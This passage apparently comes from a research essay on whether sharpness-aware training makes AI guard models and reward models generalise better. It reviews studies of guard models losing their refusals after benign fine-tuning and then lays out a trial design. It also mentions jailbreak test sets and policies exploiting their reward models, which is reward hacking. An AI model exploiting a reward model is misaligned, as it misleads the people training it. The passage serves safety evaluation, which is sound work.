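Fine-tuning a guard model changes its own weights, so flatness is more directly relevant here than it is for a probe on an updated language model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, refused 85 per cent of harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards, when all its outputs were ambiguous.

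Their remedy compares the model's activations with those of the original guard model during fine-tuning. It penalises changes along 32 directions chosen to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The penalty for each layer is

‖F × U(h − h₀)‖²

where h and h₀ are the new and original activations, U picks out the 32 directions, and F gives each direction a weight. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75 per cent of the harmful prompts after fine-tuning.

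Hossain and colleagues calculate F as the average squared activation along each direction, scaled so that the weights average 1. If typical activations along two directions are 3 and 1, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2, and the same change is penalised 81 times as much along the first direction. They describe F as a measure of curvature, but the formula contains no gradients, so the weights don't measure how sharply the loss curves.

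The paper also uses "sharpening" in a different sense from SAM. For WildGuard, another guard model, the penalty lowered the attack success rate to 3.6 per cent, below that of the original model. Hossain and colleagues credit a sharper "safety subspace", meaning that the activations for harmful and harmless prompts were easier to tell apart. That could be true at a flat or a sharp minimum, so the result isn't evidence against flatness.

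The refusal rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, and a program scored the responses by looking for keywords. Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, and then to 15 with the penalty. The instruction data may also have taught the model to write answers instead of giving verdicts, which would explain why every output was ambiguous.

SAM could in principle make a guard model more resistant to this kind of damage if its developers used it in the original safety training, though Hossain and colleagues didn't test it. In their paper on outliers, Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that used SAM to make unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge from a model, more robust. The difficulty is that fine-tuning can move a model's weights much further than SAM's default radius. Moving each of three billion weights by just 0.00001 would give a total move of length 0.55, eleven times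 that radius.

### Training on paraphrases and new subjects

Paraphrases are among the cases where SAM could most plausibly help, but they are easy to generate, so a developer can train on them directly. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) found that guard models need help with paraphrases. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

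Pinneri and Louizos use a language model to paraphrase each response several times and train the guard model to give all the versions the same score. This needs no human labels. When they used the average score of the paraphrases as the target, the guard models became more consistent but less accurate, because their scores drifted towards "safe". They instead choose a target according to how the scores are spread. For example, if most of the scores are low and a few are much higher, the target is near the low ones.

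Across six guard models, the average rate at which a paraphrase flipped the label fell from 36 to 15 per cent. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset with human labels, rose by 1.6 percentage points on average. Five models improved and one got very slightly worse.

The method worked less well on styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. For responses that Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, the flip rate fell from 58 to 37 per cent, but for those that Granite Guardian had confidently rated safe, it rose from 19 to 27 per cent. Nobody seems to have compared this method with SAM or combined the two.

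A guard model may lack the knowledge to recognise harm in a subject that is new to it. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request could be an attempt to mislead investors. A guard model that doesn't connect the word with finance may miss the harm.

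Choi and colleagues built a training set of about 57,000 examples, roughly 20,000 of them on finance, medicine and law. On a test set labelled by experts in these fields, their guard model beat WildGuard by up to 8.9 per cent on prompts and 15.3 per cent on responses. They created the specialist training and test examples in much the same way, so the test was closer to their model's training data than to WildGuard's. The gain therefore shows the value of collecting data on a new subject, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a subject its developers hadn't thought of.

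## How should sharpness-aware training be tested on a safety model?

Researchers could run the missing trial with public data and modest hardware. Feng and colleagues released the data for MOOD and ran every experiment on a single A100 graphics processor. Designing the trial is harder, because extra compute, better tuning or a lucky random seed could each improve results as much as SAM is likely to.

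### Separate the domains first

The researchers divide the domains into one group for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. They fix every setting and the statistical analysis before looking at the test results, so that those results can't influence any choice.

Similar failures should go in the same group. In MOOD, training a guard model on hidden tool use raised its recall on lying about tools from 0.6 to 28.4 per cent. If one of these failures were in the training group and the other in the test group, the test would be much easier than it looked.

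People should also relabel a sample from every domain using one written definition of harm. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake a disagreement about labels for a failure to generalise.

### Six arms with equal budgets

In this table, N is the number of training steps for SAM:

| Arm | Gradients per step | Steps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | N | What is the starting point? |
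| Ordinary training, extra compute | 1 | up to 2N | Would longer training do as well? |
| SAM | 2 | N | Does SAM help? |
| Weight averaging | 1 | up to 2N | Would averaging checkpoints do as well? |
| Random perturbation | 2 | N | Does the uphill direction matter? |
| Ordinary training with added paraphrases | 1 | up to 2N | Would better data help more? |

The longer runs need a learning-rate schedule that covers all their steps. If the rate falls to zero after N steps, the extra steps don't change the weights. Longer training can also overfit, so the researchers use the validation domains to decide when to stop.

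The random arm averages the gradients at two random points, each at distance ρ from the current weights, with ρ set to the value chosen for SAM. It therefore uses about as much compute per step as SAM. The compute total for the paraphrase arm should also include generating the paraphrases.

SAM and ordinary training should also get the same number of tuning runs. SAM has an extra setting, ρ, so trying six values of it with each of six learning rates takes 36 runs, while ordinary training takes six. If all these settings are equally good and validation scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 36 scores will be about 0.85 points higher on average than the best of six. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found a similar effect with random seeds, where the best of many runs scored substantially higher than a typical run.

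Every arm should therefore get the same number of attempts, for example 36 combinations of learning rate and one other setting. That setting could be weight decay for both ordinary training and the random arm, which keeps SAM's ρ. The researchers then retrain each arm's chosen configuration with new seeds and report only those runs.

Using one configuration everywhere makes the test unfair. Feng and colleagues used the same configuration for all their model sizes, and average recall for the guard model with both OOD detectors fell from 45.7 per cent at 9 billion parameters to 40.8 per cent at 27 billion. They suspect the larger model needed different settings.

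### Choosing ρ for an unseen domain

Researchers usually choose ρ by measuring accuracy on a random tenth of the training conversations, held out from training, but these contain the same misleading cues as the rest. Suppose a guard model relies less on violent wording when trained with a larger ρ. With a small ρ, it might get 96 per cent right on the held-out conversations and 60 per cent on a new domain where programmers often talk about killing processes. With a larger ρ, it might get 94 and 70 per cent. Choosing ρ by held-out accuracy would then select the smaller value, even though the larger one does better on the new domain.

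*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports this kind of mismatch in image classifiers and attributes it to spurious correlations in the validation data. Safety data contain similar correlations. Fomin found that 28 per cent of the features that mattered most to classifiers of malicious prompts were shortcuts that depended on which datasets were in the training mix.

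Leaving out whole domains for validation doesn't reliably help, though it seems the obvious remedy. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers with 64 configurations per task and compared two selection rules. The first chose the configuration with the best score on a random split. The second took the 16 best by that score, then chose the one that did best and most evenly on left-out training domains. Zaveri fixed the second rule before testing it on 14 domains from two new datasets.

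The second rule raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points (95 per cent interval −0.7 to 1.0) and lowered it in nine of the 14 domains. This may be because each validation model trains on one fewer domain than the final model. The configurations varied in learning rate, weight decay and four other settings, but not in ρ, so the best way to choose ρ is still an open question.

A third option is to alter the validation examples. *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) found that augmented validation images were better than ordinary ones for choosing methods and settings. For a guard model, the researchers could translate or disguise the validation prompts, but paraphrasing them would favour the arm trained on paraphrases.

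Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating the selection rule as part of the training method. For this trial, a reasonable rule is to choose the configuration with the highest average recall on the validation domains over three seeds. The researchers should then repeat the selection with a random split. If SAM performs better under only one of the two rules, its benefit depends on how developers tune it.

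### Measuring sharpness

Researchers should measure sharpness on the same training examples for every arm, both overall and within each training domain. Since no single measure suits all data, they should report the average rise in loss under random perturbations as well as the worst-case rise.

To keep differences in confidence from distorting the comparison, researchers can divide each model's outputs by a single constant, chosen so that the average margin is the same in every arm. Unlike normalising each example separately, this preserves the differences between clear and borderline examples.

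MOOD's guard models use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to those weights. The rescaling problem therefore arises within each pair, but researchers can avoid it by measuring sharpness on the combined weights. They should also search a wide range of ρ values, since SAM's usual default comes from training all the weights of image networks.

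### Measuring errors

Each model needs its own threshold, set to flag 1 per cent of familiar safe conversations. Otherwise, a small difference in the false-positive rate could look like a benefit from SAM, because a model can gain recall just by flagging more of everything. In MOOD, the guard model's average recall was 33.7 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, 38.8 at 1 per cent and 44.1 at 2 per cent.

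The report should also give the false-positive rate on unfamiliar safe conversations, such as MOOD's 500 Swahili ones. Even if a model flags none of the 500, its true false-positive rate on such conversations could be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

Averages can hide large differences between domains, so the researchers should report recall for every domain and identify the worst. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing only the seed of a toxicity classifier left its balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. The worst domain in MOOD is insecure code, where the guard model's recall is zero, so worst-domain recall alone might not distinguish between the arms.

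Measuring calibration requires safe and unsafe conversations from the same domain. MOOD's seven sets of unseen failures contain only unsafe conversations, so a model that labelled every conversation unsafe with 99 per cent confidence would look almost perfectly calibrated on them.

### How many conversations?

MOOD has 583 jailbreak conversations. If a guard model catches 40 per cent of them, the standard error of its recall is

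√(0.4 × 0.6 / 583) ≈ 0.020

or 2 percentage points. A rise from 40 to 42 per cent is only 12 more conversations. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, so a 2-point gain from one run shows nothing.

Comparing the models on the same conversations is more precise, because only the conversations they disagree on affect the difference. Suppose SAM catches 36 conversations that ordinary training misses and misses 24 that ordinary training catches. The gain is still 12 conversations, but the standard error falls to about √60/583, or 1.3 points. If the counts were 16 and 4, the standard error would be 0.8 points, and the gain would be statistically significant for these two models.

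The threshold adds more uncertainty. One per cent of MOOD's 2,160 familiar safe conversations is only about 22, and that number varies by about 5 by chance. The true false-positive rate could therefore be between about 0.6 and 1.4 per cent. Judging by MOOD's results at different rates, this could raise or lower recall by roughly 3 points. Using the same safe conversations for every arm cancels some of the error, but estimating the rate to within 0.1 points would take about 38,000 of them.

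### How many training runs?

Even a clear difference between two models may come from their random seeds. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness scores of models fine-tuned in the same way ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case. Seeds tend to matter more on unfamiliar data. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 1,000 image classifiers in the same way and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.26 on sketches.

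The variation can be far larger in text classifiers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, report that their 100 BERT models scored within 1.2 points of one another on familiar data, but accuracy on the test for the word-overlap shortcut had a standard deviation of 12 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number of runs needed in each arm:

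n ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true gain. The constant 3.24 gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A language model fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, so σ was about 4.4 points. With that σ, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 102 runs per arm. It would take 21 if σ were 2 points, and about 756 if σ were 12, as it was for BERT.

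Pairing can reduce these numbers if the paired runs share something important. Using the same seed in both arms probably isn't enough, because SAM changes the weights from the first step, and Jordan confirmed earlier evidence that tiny differences at the start of training can produce the full variation between runs.

Starting both arms from the same pretrained model is more promising. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) safety-trained 75 small pretrained models twice each, with different seeds, and measured how often each resulting model failed to refuse jailbreaks. The pretraining data explained 49 per cent of the variation, the particular pretrained model 32 per cent and the safety-training seed 19 per cent.

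Among models with the same pretraining data, the choice of pretrained model therefore accounted for about 63 per cent of the remaining variation. If this also held for guard models, and SAM helped every pretrained model equally, pairing would cut the runs needed per arm from 102 to about 38. These runs should cover several pretrained models, since a result from one may not hold for another.

The baseline also needs repeated runs. *RealGuard* (2026) compares three runs of a new guard model at each of three sizes with an earlier model, GuardReasoner. The gains were 1.0 to 1.8 points and statistically significant after correction for three comparisons. But the analysis treats GuardReasoner's single score at each size as fixed, so it can't show whether that score came from a lucky or unlucky run.

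More runs don't make up for having few domains. If SAM had no effect, there would still be about a one in eight chance of it winning in at least six of MOOD's seven domains or losing in at least six. Winning in all seven would be stronger evidence, though weakened by the fact that two of the domains are similar kinds of tool deception. The main comparison should be between SAM and ordinary training with extra compute, measured by average recall on the unseen domains. Researchers should specify this in advance and correct the other results for multiple comparisons.

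### An extra test for reward models

For a reward model, the researchers should measure accuracy on unseen preference pairs instead of recall. They should then run a harder test by optimising a policy against the reward model from each arm. They can start by sampling many responses and picking the one the reward model scores highest, which takes less compute, and then use reinforcement learning.

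The model that judges the final responses should be built on a different pretrained model from the reward model, and people should check a sample of its verdicts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed on unfamiliar responses, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Policies became highly tuned to the particular reward model used to train them. A judge built on the same pretrained model as that reward model might share its errors and miss responses that exploit them.

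Researchers should compare policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved less has had less opportunity to exploit its reward model. They should also plot the judge's score throughout training. Each reward model needs several policy runs so that the result doesn't depend on one unlucky run.

### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome on the unseen domains | Conclusion |
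|---|---|
| SAM beats all the other arms and its models are flatter | SAM helps, and flatness is a plausible reason |
| SAM beats both ordinary arms but its models are no flatter | SAM helps for some other reason |
| SAM's models are flatter but no more accurate | Flatness is not enough for these failures |
| SAM beats ordinary training only when it has more compute | Longer training explains the gain |
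| Random perturbation does as well as SAM | The uphill direction is unnecessary |
| Weight averaging or paraphrases do better than SAM | Developers should try those first |
| SAM helps with jailbreaks but not with insecure code or deception about tools | SAM helps with new forms of known harms, not new kinds of harm |
| Average recall rises but one domain gets worse | The benefit depends on which failures matter most |
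| A reward model is more accurate but its policy is no better | The gain doesn't withstand optimisation |
| The interval for SAM's gain includes both zero and 2 points | The trial needs more runs or more conversations |
| The whole interval is below 1 point | Any benefit is probably too small to justify the cost |
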